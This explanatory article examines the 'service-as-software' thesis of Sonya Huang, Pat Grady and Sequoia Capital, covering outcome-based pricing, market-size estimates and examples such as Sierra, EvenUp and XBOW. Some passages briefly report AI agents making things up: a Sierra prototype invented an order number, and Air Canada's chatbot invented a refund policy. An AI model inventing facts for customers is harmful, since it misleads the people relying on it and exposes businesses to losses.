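# The "service-as-software" thesis of Sonya Huang and Sequoia Capital

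## Before October 2024: selling seats and the first proposals to sell work

Service-as-software is a way of selling artificial intelligence (AI) in which the vendor sells finished work instead of access to a tool for doing it. A company can buy bookkeeping software and employ someone to operate it, or it can pay a vendor whose AI keeps the books. The idea interests investors because companies spend far more on staff and outside service firms than on software. Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made the case for it in October 2024 in the essay "Generative AI's Act o1".

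Sequoia raises money, mostly from universities, foundations and other nonprofits, and invests it in young technology companies. Grady has worked there since 2007 and became one of its two leaders in November 2025, when the firm managed $56 billion, according to Garfinkle (2025), in *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia’s steward*. Huang joined in 2018 after working at TPG Capital and Goldman Sachs, and focuses on AI and data infrastructure, according to her INBOUND conference biography, *Sonya Huang*.

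Huang and Grady both have a financial interest in the argument. Huang's profile on Sequoia's site, *Sonya Huang*, lists stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain, whose products other companies use to build AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and take actions, such as looking up an order and issuing a refund). Grady's profile, *Pat Grady*, lists investments including Pilot, which sells bookkeeping and tax preparation as a service, and Paid, which makes billing software for companies that sell AI agents. Sequoia has since put about $10 billion behind AI and reindustrialization, Dina (2026) reported in *‘We simply don’t see the need’*.

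### What a seat is worth

Most business software is now sold as software-as-a-service, or SaaS. The vendor runs the program on its own servers, and the customer pays a subscription to use it over the internet. Vendors have usually charged by the seat, meaning a fixed fee for each person who may use the software.

Seat-based pricing ties the vendor's revenue to the customer's headcount. Suppose a company has 50 people answering customer questions and pays $100 a month for each person's software seat, or $60,000 a year. If the vendor improves the software so that 30 people can handle the same questions, the company needs only 30 seats, and the vendor's annual revenue from it falls by two fifths, to $36,000.

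The headcount also limits what a seat can cost. Sarah Tavel, a general partner at the venture firm Benchmark, explained why in a February 2024 interview with the investor Auren Hoffman on the podcast World of DaaS (*Sarah Tavel, Benchmark Capital GP*). Application software makes employees more productive, so its value to the buyer is a percentage of what those employees cost. A 10% improvement in a senior engineer's output is worth much more than a 10% improvement in a recruiter's. In both cases the vendor can charge only part of the gain, and the customer still pays the employee.

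Software budgets are therefore much smaller than payroll and outsourcing budgets. A later Sequoia essay, excerpted in Briefly's *Services*, gives the example of a company that spends $10,000 a year on the accounting program QuickBooks and $120,000 on the accountant who closes the books. In a September 2026 briefing, Grady put the software market for the whole economy at $650 billion and the services market at $10 trillion to $20 trillion, about 15 to 30 times as large, according to *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026).

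Two other ways of charging do not depend on the number of users. Under usage-based pricing, the buyer pays for each unit consumed, whether or not the task succeeds. The company above might pay ten cents for every message an AI sends to its customers. Under outcome-based pricing, the buyer pays only when the AI achieves an agreed result. In customer service this is usually a resolution, meaning the AI settles a customer's issue without a human taking over, and the company might pay a dollar for each one. The vendor bears the cost of failed conversations. Many vendors use hybrid pricing, typically a seat or platform fee plus usage charges.

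### Tavel's proposal: "Sell work, not software"

In August 2023, Tavel argued for moving away from per-seat pricing in an essay titled "AI startups: Sell work, not software". The first startups built on large language models were mostly selling copilots, AI tools that workers direct while remaining responsible for the results. Tavel thought these companies were still selling productivity, as SaaS vendors had, and that founders should consider selling the work itself.

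The essay's main example was EvenUp, a company that serves personal injury lawyers in the United States. Before negotiating with an insurer, these lawyers prepare a demand package, a document that summarizes the case, adds up medical costs and lost wages, and recommends a settlement figure. According to Tavel, EvenUp took in the case records, produced the package and charged for each one, instead of selling law firms a drafting tool by the seat. Tavel put the productivity gain at 10% for such a tool and 95% for the finished document.

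Those percentages limit what a vendor can charge. If a law firm spends $1,000 of staff time on a package, a tool that saves 10% of the time is worth at most $100 to the firm, while a service that removes 95% of it is worth up to $950, so the service's vendor can base its price on the cost of a person doing the task. Tavel presented no measurements to support either percentage, and in the interview the figure for the tool was 15%. The 95% also applies to only one document, which is a small part of what a lawyer or paralegal does. The seller of a finished package also has to pay for producing and correcting it, while a seller of drafting tools leaves the corrections to the customer.

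Tavel describes the law firm paying for each document it receives, and does not mention the fee depending on whether the insurer settles. Charging by the package is therefore not quite outcome-based pricing either, since a vendor can sell work without taking on the risk that it fails to achieve what the customer wanted.

Tavel also had a competitive reason for the advice. An established software company can add a copilot to a product its customers already use, so a startup selling a copilot starts at a disadvantage. A startup that sells work can enter markets that may have no software incumbent, including some too small to have supported a software company. Bret Taylor, co-founder of the customer-service AI company Sierra, later said on Sequoia's podcast that incumbents find it harder than startups to move from subscriptions to outcome-based pricing (*How AI is Reinventing Software Business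 Models*).

Tavel suggested that founders choose which work to sell by checking whether a specialized outsourcing industry already does it, a test the essay called crude. If one does, customers have already separated the task from their own employees' jobs, agreed to let an outsider do it, and budgeted for it. Tavel recommended looking for opportunities in the service lists of business process outsourcing firms, which run call centers, data entry and similar operations for other companies. The AI seller would then compete with the outsourcer rather than another software vendor. Hoffman objected that companies mostly keep sales work in-house. Tavel agreed that selling such work would require buyers to change their habits more, but thought hiring difficulties would make some of them willing, and gave the example of Zuma, a startup that automates the question-and-answer and scheduling work of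 apartment leasing agents.

The proposal depends on how much of the work the AI can do. Tavel told World of DaaS that a startup should be able to automate at least 80% of it from the start, but admitted to not knowing the true threshold. Investors had seen companies promise to climb from 20% to 80% over time. Tavel did not believe this happened, because the human part of the business tends to turn a company back into an ordinary service firm. For the same reason, Tavel was skeptical of buying existing call centers to automate them, a plan that looked better suited to private equity than to venture capital.

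EvenUp's later history suggests that this condition is hard to meet. Tavel had mentioned that the company kept some people in the process to check quality. By February 2025 there were more than 100 of them, including lawyers, paralegals and medical professionals, who reviewed and redrafted thousands of documents each week, according to EvenUp's *Leveraging AI & Human Review in Demand Letters* (2025). The company warned that relying on AI alone for demand letters could be "borderline malpractice". Its own figures help explain the warning, since its AI matched dates of service to medical providers with only 90% accuracy, though that was well above the 68% it reported for OpenAI's GPT-4. EvenUp was advertising its reviewers as an advantage over rivals, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of unaided AI.

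In May 2026 EvenUp expanded further into services by announcing "Pre-Litigation as a Service", which combines AI with the company's own case-management staff in the United States to handle the whole stage of a case before a lawsuit (EvenUp, 2026). Legaltech Monitor's *EvenUp extends beyond software with launch of pre-litigation as a service* (2026) described the result as an outsourced operations partner for law firms. Tavel's leading example thus kept selling work and found buyers for more of it, but people still did much of that work. Their wages reduce EvenUp's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product or service.

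Tavel had a second worry about margins. The essay ended by warning that a startup selling work will see its margin squeezed away unless it also escapes competition. If rival startups can rent the same language models, they can produce similar demand packages and undercut one another until the price falls toward the cost of production. The savings on labor then go to the law firm. In the interview, Tavel said that a seller of work learns from every exchange with its customers and gets better at handling exceptions, much as an employee does, and that a newcomer would lack this knowledge. In *Sell doing the job instead of selling software licenses*, Torstensson expected delivering the work to pay significantly better than licensing software, but to be harder to run.

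### Foundation Capital and the $4.6 trillion

Tavel had described a way to choose and price products but had not estimated the size of the market. In April 2024, another venture firm, Foundation Capital, supplied both an estimate and the phrase "service as software." *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* defined the new model by who is responsible for the result. A software company sells access to a tool that the customer must use to achieve the outcome, while a service company is responsible for the outcome itself. Instead of selling QuickBooks, the firm wrote, a vendor would offer tax services from an AI accountant.

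It put the opportunity at $4.6 trillion. Half was salaries worldwide in four groups of jobs, and half was spending on outsourced services, for which it cited the research company Gartner.

| Component | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Sales and marketing salaries | $1.1 trillion |
| Software engineering salaries | nearly $1 trillion |
| Security and human resources salaries | about $0.2 trillion (the remainder) |
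| Outsourced IT and business process services | $2.3 trillion |
| Total | $4.6 trillion |

This is an addressable market, the total yearly spending that a product could in principle compete for. Foundation Capital, however, introduced it as the answer to how much work AI would "do away with". Estimating that would require knowing what share of each job AI can do, but the sum includes every dollar of salary in the four groups, whether it pays for typing up call notes or for negotiating a contract. The firm acknowledged that people would still design workflows, make spot checks and look into problem cases, but it did not subtract their pay. It also did not account for lower prices. If AI does a task for a tenth of what a person charged, $100 of labor spending becomes $10 of revenue for the vendor, unless customers buy more of the work because it is cheaper. Tavel thought they often would, and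 pointed to the translation company DeepL, a Benchmark investment.

The two halves probably overlap too. Foundation Capital counted more than 30 million software engineers and data scientists, whose combined pay of nearly $1 trillion works out to about $33,000 each. An average that low suggests that the count includes many engineers in lower-wage countries. By the firm's figures, India alone exports about $240 billion of IT services a year, and much of that money pays engineers. Their wages would be counted as salaries in the first half and again in the second, as part of the outsourcer's bill. The firm did not publish enough detail to show how large the double count is.

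Another problem is that the second half of the sum appears to be a forecast for 2028. Gartner estimated IT services at $1.5 trillion in 2024, rising to $2.3 trillion by 2028. With the 2024 figure, the total would have been nearer $3.8 trillion, before adding business process services, which Gartner expected to reach $303 billion by 2027. Foundation Capital also cited a Gartner projection that AI would add $28 billion to the business process market over four years, less than a tenth of that market's expected size.

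Foundation Capital's illustration of the scale has a similar weakness, because it compares the revenue of one vendor among many with the pay of an entire profession. Salesforce, whose software helps sales staff keep track of customers, earned $35 billion a year, while companies worldwide paid $1.1 trillion in sales and marketing salaries. The firm also had a stake in the conclusion. It named several companies in its portfolio as examples, among them Wizia, which sells an AI that writes and sends sales emails, and it closed by inviting founders in the field to get in touch. Payrolls are still far larger than software budgets on any of these counts, but the $4.6 trillion gives little indication of what sellers of AI work could expect to earn.

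Other writers made similar proposals before October 2024. *The AI Workforce Is Here* recommended automating a workflow that normally requires people in many different jobs, so that the product replaces an entire service business, such as a law firm or a broker.

Huang and Grady, meanwhile, had been writing more about what AI could do than about how to charge for it. Sequoia's *Generative AI’s Act Two*, which they published in September 2023, a month after Tavel's essay, described AI that could resolve a share of a company's support tickets on its own. They worried most that users did not stay. The median generative AI app drew 14% of its monthly users on a given day, compared with 60% to 65% for some of the best consumer companies. They did not propose selling work, charging for outcomes or competing for labor budgets, and the one business model they singled out was a subscription that let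 users skip the queue for better models. They took up the commercial argument in October 2024, fourteen months after Tavel's essay and half a year after Foundation Capital began using the phrase "service as software", so they originated neither the idea nor the phrase.

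## October 2024: the argument of "Generative AI's Act o1"

Huang and Grady's essay came out on October 9, 2024, according to a reprint in Machine Learning Times (2024). The title refers to o1, a model OpenAI had previewed a few weeks earlier. Sequoia Capital's front page credited the essay to "Sonya Huang, Pat Grady, and o1".

Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act o1* argues that models had begun to reason at the time of use, which made capable agents possible. It adds that turning a general model into a dependable product still took engineering specific to each kind of work, which left room for companies other than the model makers. Because those companies could sell finished work, it concludes, their market was services, "measured in the trillions of dollars", whereas the move to cloud software had been a $350 billion opportunity.

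### Reasoning models and the companies built on them

Earlier language models answered at once from patterns they had learned in training. OpenAI's o1 uses extra computing time on a problem before it replies. Engineers call this inference-time compute, where inference means running a trained model. Huang and Grady compared o1 with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players from about 30 million moves. During a game it simulated possible continuations, scored them and played the move with the highest expected value. It played better when it had more time. OpenAI had reported that o1's reasoning likewise improved as it used more computing power per question.

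A program can score a simulated game of Go by playing it to the end and test code by running it, but it has no comparable way to score the first draft of an essay or a summary of a long document. Huang and Grady gave this as the reason o1 was better at coding, mathematics and science than at open-ended tasks such as writing. Much of the work companies buy from lawyers and consultants is also open-ended, but Huang and Grady did not address this problem again when they estimated the market.

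"Generative AI's Act o1" offers more support for the second step of its argument, the need for engineering around the model. It calls this engineering a cognitive architecture, meaning the sequence of code and model calls that turns a request into an action. One example is Factory, which sells coding agents it calls droids. To move a program from one system to another, a droid maps the dependencies, proposes changes, adds tests and asks a person to review them. After approval, it makes the changes across all the files and merges the code if the tests pass.

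Sierra, the customer-service company, had measured the gap between a bare model and a usable agent. Its co-founder Clay Bavor described the results to Grady and another Sequoia partner, Ravi Gupta, in a mid-2024 podcast, *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*. Sierra's researchers had built a test in which one AI plays a customer and another has to complete the request using software tools. The best model on its own succeeded in 61% of conversations about returning goods and 35% of those about changing airline reservations. One of Sierra's early prototypes skipped to the last step of a returns procedure and made up an order number. Fortune (2024) reported that Sierra's finished agents used four or five models for each message, so one might write the reply while another guarded against invented facts. Bavor said the agents resolved more than 70% of inquiries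 at one customer.

Bavor was selling this engineering, but the test results support the claim that applications needed it in 2024. They also complicate the argument's first step. Sierra's agents were already at work before o1 came out, so better reasoning could improve such agents but was not needed to create them.

It was less clear whether the room for application companies would last. Huang and Grady pointed to fierce competition among model makers, which had cut the price of using GPT-4 by 98% in about a year. They also thought that AI researchers had no wish to learn the details of every industry's workflows, and that it was rational for the labs to stop at selling access to their models, though this was a guess about other companies' strategy. Near the end of the essay, they added that techniques from existing cognitive architectures were being built into the models, which they expected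 to make applications more robust. This change would also make rival applications easier to build, which was how Tavel had expected the margins on selling work to disappear.

### How Sierra charges

Huang and Grady drew three contrasts between cloud software companies and the new AI companies:

| | Cloud companies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Profit pool | Software | Services |
| Unit of sale | Dollars per seat | Dollars per outcome |
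| Sales method | Bottom-up: employees adopt the product with little help from the vendor | Top-down: the vendor works closely with the buyer's management and has to earn its trust |

A profit pool is the total profit that sellers in a market earn. The trillions in the essay refer to the size of the services market. Service firms pay much of their revenue in wages, so their profit pool is much smaller.

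The essay used Sierra as its example of selling by the outcome. Consumer companies put Sierra's agent on their websites to talk with customers, and Sierra "gets paid per resolution". Sierra co-founder Bret Taylor said on Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2025 that, for its median customer, the company negotiates a rate in advance and charges it each time the agent resolves an issue on its own. If the agent has to pass the customer to a person, the conversation is free. Taylor compared the fee to a salesperson's commission.

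Sierra's own explanation, *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, is less absolute. Escalated conversations are free "in most cases", and Sierra and its client agree beforehand on what counts as an outcome. It can be a resolution, an extra sale or a customer who decides not to cancel. Where the agent only greets customers or routes them to the right department, Sierra may charge per conversation whatever the result, which is usage-based pricing.

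Sierra earns more as its agent improves, unlike a vendor that sells seats. Buyers can also compare its fee directly with the cost of a phone call, which Bavor put at $12 or $13. Taylor expected that in ten years buyers would compare AI agents with one another instead of with human labor, so vendors would have smaller savings to point to.

Taylor also doubted that one pricing model would suit every buyer. Taylor had heard, but could not confirm, that LinkedIn first charged for its recruiting products by usage, then switched to a subscription after finding that human resources departments had little freedom to vary their spending.

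The third contrast has a drawback that Huang and Grady did not discuss. Sierra needs skilled people to set up the product that replaces other people's labor. Its deployment team of product managers and engineers treats each customer's agent as a new product and has to learn rules that nobody has written down. For instance, a shop with an official 30-day return policy may quietly allow 45 days for returning customers. *Sierra AI Pricing*, from Intercom's rival agent Fin, puts a typical Sierra deployment at three to seven months. Bavor wanted the team to automate itself out of a job eventually.

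### From copilot to autopilot

Sierra can charge only when its AI agent solves a customer's problem partly because a human agent takes over when it fails. The customer then loses some time and Sierra gives up its fee. Huang and Grady called this a "graceful failure mode" and acknowledged that not every company has one. They had seen other companies start with a copilot, whose work a person checks, and use that experience to earn the chance to sell an autopilot, which does the work itself and is sold to whoever needs it done.

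A handover protects the customer only if the AI detects that it is failing. Bavor gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot made up a bereavement policy more generous than the real one. The customer claimed the refund, and the airline lost in court. Nobody had stepped in, because the answer looked fine. Sierra tries to catch such errors by having other models check the main agent's replies. In legal or accounting work, a mistake can stay hidden much longer than in a chat about a refund, so the copilot stage matters more there.

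Huang and Grady's example of the path from copilot to autopilot was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but in 2024 it was still mostly at the start of that path. Oege de Moor, who created it, recalled in late 2024 that the team had speculated four years earlier about a version that could fix bugs on its own, and said that this ability was now emerging (*XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, another episode of Sequoia's podcast). The essay names no company that had completed the move to autopilot. Until a company does, it competes mostly for software budgets, and Tavel had doubted that startups could make the move gradually.

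### XBOW and the claim that cheaper work enlarges a market

Huang and Grady argued that agents would expand the market for services by lowering the cost of each additional piece of work. Their example was XBOW, the company de Moor founded after leaving GitHub. XBOW automates penetration tests, in which a company has experts attack its computer systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. A typical test costs around $18,000, de Moor said, so companies order one only once or twice a year, although their software changes constantly. Many also have trouble finding testers. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with XBOW* cited a survey in which nearly two thirds of organizations called this their biggest difficulty in running a testing program.

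Whether lower prices enlarge the market depends on how much more testing companies buy. If the price fell from $18,000 to $1,800, a company that now buys one test a year would have to buy ten for sellers to earn the same amount from it, and more than ten for the market to grow. A company that tests its software after every change could easily buy more than that, and others might start testing for the first time. Tax returns are different because a company needs only one a year, however cheap they become. Huang and Grady supported the claim with one favorable case and gave no figures for how buyers had responded to lower prices.

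They did have evidence that the technology worked. In August 2024, XBOW reported a comparison of its system with five professional testers on 104 new exercises, each solved by finding a hidden piece of data. The professionals had 40 hours. The most experienced solved 85% of the exercises and the next best 59%. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes, though the top human still beat it on the hardest exercises. The company noted that this was a controlled setting and that it had yet to report results on real web applications. Those results came in 2025, when XBOW ranked first worldwide for the second quarter on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws to companies (XBOW, 2025).

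Penetration testing also suits a reasoning model unusually well, because the AI can try an attack many times and software can check whether it worked. In this respect, penetration testing is much closer to Go or coding than to drafting a contract.

Huang, who co-hosted the podcast with de Moor, described XBOW as a case study for a broader thesis that AI is "really expanding and dramatically changing the nature" of markets that had been less interesting to investors. She also called it one of the first examples of service-as-software and expected it to set a precedent for pricing. De Moor, however, planned to sell a license priced by the number of engineers at the customer, with a set number of "attack hours" included and more available for an extra fee. Under this hybrid pricing, the customer pays whether or not XBOW finds anything. Huang responded that XBOW could draw on services budgets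 while keeping a software company's gross margin. Like EvenUp, XBOW could therefore compete for labor spending without charging by the outcome.

### What the change could mean for one support desk

Huang and Grady did not work through the change for a single customer, but an example with illustrative figures shows how it could affect a vendor's revenue. A company employs 100 support staff at $50,000 a year each, and they handle 1 million issues a year, so each issue costs $5 in labor. Selling the company software seats for the staff at $100 a month each would bring a vendor $120,000 a year. Selling it an agent that resolves 60% of the issues at $0.99 apiece, Fin's published price, would bring in $594,000, compared with the $3 million the company spends on labor for those issues.

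| | Calculation | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's revenue from seats | 100 × $100 × 12 | $120,000 |
| Vendor's revenue from the agent | 600,000 × $0.99 | $594,000 |
| Labor the agent replaces | 60% of $5 million | $3,000,000 |

The vendor earns about five times as much from the agent as it would from seats, but only a fifth of the wages the agent replaces. The customer keeps the other $2.4 million if it can cut its support staff by 60%. It may not be able to, since, as Bavor noted, people often get the hardest cases. If the issues the agent resolves had taken up only 40% of the staff's time, the agent would replace $2 million of labor and the customer would save $1.4 million. The vendor's gain also depends on the price, and at 20 cents per resolution it would earn no more from the agent than from seats.

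If vendors collect the same fifth of the labor spending they replace, they have to replace nearly $1.8 trillion of it to earn the essay's figure of $350 billion. Huang and Grady used Sierra as an example to support their claim that a vendor can compete for labor budgets. For the rest of the argument's last step, they assumed that AI could do a large share of the work in most services and that prices would hold up. They did not show how they had arrived at either the $350 billion or the trillions.

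"Generative AI's Act o1" counted about 20 application companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that had come out of the shift to the cloud, and about 20 more from the shift to mobile. It suggested that AI would produce a similar number, although it described AI's market as many times larger.

### Doubts about established software companies

Earlier in 2024, Sequoia's limited partners, the institutions whose money it invests, had asked whether AI would destroy the cloud companies it already owned. Huang and Grady's answer at first was a strong "no", because established companies could use the same models as startups and already had the customers and the data. They thought startups should go after work that AI could automate rather than compete with the incumbents.

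By October they were "no longer so sure". They thought they might be underestimating how much engineering it takes to turn a model into a reliable product. They also recalled that companies selling software for customers' own servers had once dismissed SaaS as easy to copy. But SaaS required different ways of developing, selling and charging for software, and few of the older companies made the change.

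Huang and Grady's new evidence was Day.ai, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Companies pay consultants billions of dollars to adapt Salesforce to their needs. Day.ai's product sets itself up using a user's email, calendar and answers to a one-page questionnaire. Huang and Grady conceded that it lacked some features but said, without giving a number, that people were already switching to it. Day.ai posed a different kind of threat from Sierra because it competed directly with existing software. They left open whether AI companies could both sell work and replace software.

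### Which of the companies Sequoia had backed

Huang and Grady listed six companies as examples of the new applications. Sequoia had invested in at least five of them before the essay appeared:

| Company | Description in the essay | Sequoia's investment by October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey | AI lawyer | Led its Series A round in 2023 |
| Glean | AI work assistant | Co-led its $100 million Series C round in 2022 |
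| Factory | AI software engineer | Led its $15 million Series A round in June 2024 |
| Abridge | AI medical scribe | No known investment |
| XBOW | AI pentester | Led its $20 million seed round in July 2024 |
| Sierra | AI customer support agent | Invested alongside Benchmark, Tavel's firm; $110 million raised by February 2024 |

The evidence for these investments comes mostly from Sequoia and the companies themselves, in Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Harvey* and *Partnering with Glean*, Factory's funding announcement (2024) and XBOW's seed-round announcement. Fortune reported the Sierra investment. Huang is the Sequoia partner responsible for Glean, according to *Arvind Jain*, Sequoia's page about the company's founder. The essay does not mention any of these holdings, although it is openly written from an investor's perspective and calls applications the most interesting layer for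 venture capital.

Sequoia had also measured one of these markets by services spending before the essay. When it announced its investment in Harvey in 2023, it described a legal market of more than $300 billion in the United States alone. But it presented the product as a way to make lawyers more productive and did not propose that Harvey sell legal work in their place.

Abridge appears to be the exception. Neither Abridge (2024), published eight months before the essay, nor Abridge (2025), published four months after it, names Sequoia as an investor, and Sequoia Capital's *Our Companies* does not list the company. The same list dates Sequoia's investment in Anthropic to 2026, so the firm did not have that stake when Huang and Grady wrote the essay. Sequoia does seem to have backed Day.ai, which appears in Startups Gallery's *Top Startups Backed by Sequoia*, though that directory does not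 date the investment.

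## May 2025 to late 2026: Sequoia's restatements and the objections to them

On May 2, 2025, nearly seven months after "Generative AI's Act o1", Grady, Huang and their colleague Konstantine Buhler spoke at AI Ascent, Sequoia's yearly conference for AI founders and researchers. According to TIMEWELL, Grady said that cloud companies now take in about $400 billion a year, more than the whole software industry did when the move to the cloud began. He said AI's starting market, services and software together, was at least ten times as large as the software industry had been at that point, according to the notes in Product Geeks' *Nature doesn't like vacuum*. That puts his minimum under $4 trillion, a little below Foundation Capital's $4.6 trillion.

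In 2023, Huang and Grady worried that people who tried generative AI did not keep using it. In Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2025*, Huang reported better retention and "screaming product-market fit" in coding.

According to Product Geeks, the keynote speakers accepted that many AI companies had low gross margins but expected them to rise. Computing would get cheaper, and vendors would charge more as they moved from selling tools to selling outcomes. The speakers also predicted that AI would make labor cheap and plentiful. A vendor can charge more than it did for a tool and still charge far less than a wage, as in the support-desk calculation above. But if labor becomes cheap, the labor budget that the vendor hopes to win also shrinks.

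In August 2025, Buhler opened Sequoia's video presentation *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution* (2025) by calling AI a $10 trillion opportunity. Sequoia's page for the presentation compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which took 67 years to get from the first steam engine to the first factory system and another 144 to reach the modern assembly line. Buhler counted only 17 years from the first graphics chip in 1999 to the first "AI factory" in 2016. These dates concern the speed of change and don't show what buyers will pay. In the September 2026 briefing mentioned earlier, Grady put the entire services market at $10 trillion to $20 trillion. At today's prices, sellers of AI could therefore earn $10 trillion only by taking over at least half of all services.

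### January 2026: "Now it's possible"

Huang and Grady returned to the subject in January 2026 with *2026: This is AGI*, which loosely defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to figure things out. "Remember all that talk of selling work?" they asked founders. "Now it's possible." They called the AI applications of 2023 and 2024 "talkers" and those of 2026 and 2027 "doers". Both remarks imply that most companies could not yet sell work in October 2024, when Huang and Grady presented Sierra as already doing so.

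In Huang and Grady's view, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code had recently become able to work through a long task, notice their own mistakes and try another route. They credited two methods. AI labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success during training, to keep it on course for longer. Application companies build a harness, the software around a model that makes up for its weaknesses, for example by carrying notes from one stretch of work to the next. The second method again left room for companies other than the labs.

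Huang and Grady gave the example of a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, but cannot tell from them who is good, so it turns to recordings of conference talks. It checks which speakers have a real following, looks for signs that they are losing interest in their current jobs, rules out two of the last three and drafts an email to the third. The search takes 31 minutes. But nobody would know for months whether the agent had picked well, so a vendor paid for successful hires would have to wait that long for its money. Huang and Grady told founders to price for outcomes where possible, but did not suggest how to handle a case like this.

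They also wrote that agents could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes, and that the length of the tasks agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, going from 30 minutes to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months, which fits their prediction of day-long tasks by 2028. They extended the curve to predict that by 2034 agents could complete tasks that would take an expert a year, and by 2037 tasks that would take an expert a century.

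The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Models overtook the forecast within weeks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model's horizon on software tasks was about five hours in January, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterward, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

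But few buyers would call an agent reliable if it failed half the time. METR put the same model's horizon at an 80% success rate at only about an hour. The 80% figure matters more to a vendor that charges by outcome, because it bears the cost of failed tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 models' abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time of models' time horizons as four months. At that pace, even Huang and Grady's cautious starting point of 30 minutes would become a full day by about May 2027. Progress was slower on work that software cannot check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs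 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are research tasks, but advising a client or choosing a strategy raises the same difficulty, which Huang and Grady had noticed in o1 in 2024.

Grady and Huang went further in interviews and talks than in the essay. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declare AGI has arrived* (2026), they described an autonomous workforce that needs no human supervision. In the essay, they described people managing teams of agents, and warned that agents still made things up and sometimes confidently pursued the wrong course.

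According to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*, Huang declared 2026 the year of agents at the April event and explained how models, tools and harnesses had come together. Hunter G wrote in *Sequoia's 'This is AGI' talk, distilled* that agents could now stay on task for hours, up from tens of minutes a year earlier. Hunter G also noted two claims from the keynote that affect the case for selling work. The first was that "SaaS is dead" is backwards, because more agents will make more use of software tools, a more hopeful view of software than Huang and Grady had taken in October 2024. The second was that companies will pay agents "in tokens not salary". Tokens are the fragments of text that model makers charge for, and a buyer who knows what they cost has little reason to pay a vendor anything close to a salary.

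### Bek's ten markets

The most widely read restatement was *Services: The New Software*, a March 2026 essay by Julien Bek, an early-stage investor in Sequoia's London office. The QuickBooks example quoted earlier comes from this essay. Kahn (2026) reports in *Are services the new software?* that it passed 1 million views on X within days. Bek told Kahn that he had wanted to present one of Sequoia's investment theses and highlight startups the firm had recently backed.

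Bek began with a common worry among founders, that the next version of Claude will make their product redundant. He argued that a company selling a tool has to stay ahead of improvements in the model, while a company selling the work benefits from them because its service becomes faster and cheaper to deliver.

To choose which work to sell, Bek separated intelligence from judgement. He used "intelligence" for work that follows rules, however complex, such as turning a specification into code or clinical notes into billing codes. Judgement depends on experience and taste, as in deciding which feature to build next. Bek also applied Tavel's 2023 test of whether companies already outsource the work and so have a budget for it. He argued that replacing a vendor is easier than the reorganization needed to replace employees. His example was Crosby, which drafts confidentiality agreements for the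 companies that need them rather than selling to their lawyers. He expected companies like Crosby to start with outsourced, rule-bound tasks and later take on work that employees do.

Bek wrote that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, and he listed ten markets:

| Market | Bek's estimate of yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Management consulting | $300–400 billion |
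| Recruitment and staffing | over $200 billion |
| Supply chain and procurement | over $200 billion |
| Insurance brokerage | $140–200 billion |
| IT managed services | over $100 billion |
| Accounting and audit (outsourced, US only) | $50–80 billion |
| Healthcare billing (outsourced, US only) | $50–80 billion |
| Insurance claims adjusting | $50–80 billion |
| Tax advisory | $30–35 billion |
| Transactional legal work | $20–25 billion |
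| Total | about $1.14–1.40 trillion |

The total is 11% to 14% of Buhler's $10 trillion. Bek called the list illustrative, and it leaves out a good deal, since two entries cover only outsourced work in the United States and three have no upper limit. But two of the largest entries do not fit his own tests. He considered consulting mostly judgement and could not name a promising company in it. In procurement, he saw the opening as bargaining with the small suppliers that companies now ignore, and he acknowledged that nobody has a budget for this. Without consulting and procurement, the total is $640 billion to $800 billion.

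Investors' ratios of services to software also vary too much to be measuring the same thing. Grady's figures from September 2026 imply $15 to $30 of services for each dollar of software, compared with Bek's $6. The venture firm Madrona claimed in *Service as Software* that companies spend hundreds of dollars on wages for every dollar of software. It put business software at $900 billion a year, so even a ratio of 100 would require $90 trillion in wages, in a world economy that Buhler has put at about $120 trillion.

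### What happens when the price falls

All these estimates value work at what people charge for it today. Linas Beliūnas, who writes a newsletter on financial technology, objected in March 2026 that labor budgets "evaporate" rather than move to AI vendors at comparable prices. Beliūnas claimed that companies spend three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. That ratio compares two totals and does not show that AI took over the work those people had done. Still, AI vendors have themselves promised large discounts.

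Bret Taylor told AI Ascent 2025 that it was easy to sell a solution to a costly business problem for "an order of magnitude less money than the current cost", according to Sequoia's transcript. Bek spoke to Kahn of offering a $100 service for $80. In another interview, he gave the example of Sierra charging $5 to resolve a support ticket that costs $20 with a human agent, as TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026) reported. As in the XBOW example, a lower price leaves sellers' total revenue unchanged only if buyers purchase enough more of the work:

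| Price of the AI's work | Share of the old price | Growth in volume needed to keep spending level |
|---|---|---|
| $80 for a $100 service (Bek) | 80% | 1.25 times |
| $5 for a $20 ticket (Bek) | 25% | 4 times |
| "An order of magnitude less" (Taylor) | 10% | 10 times |
| Three cents on the dollar (Beliūnas) | 3% | 33 times |

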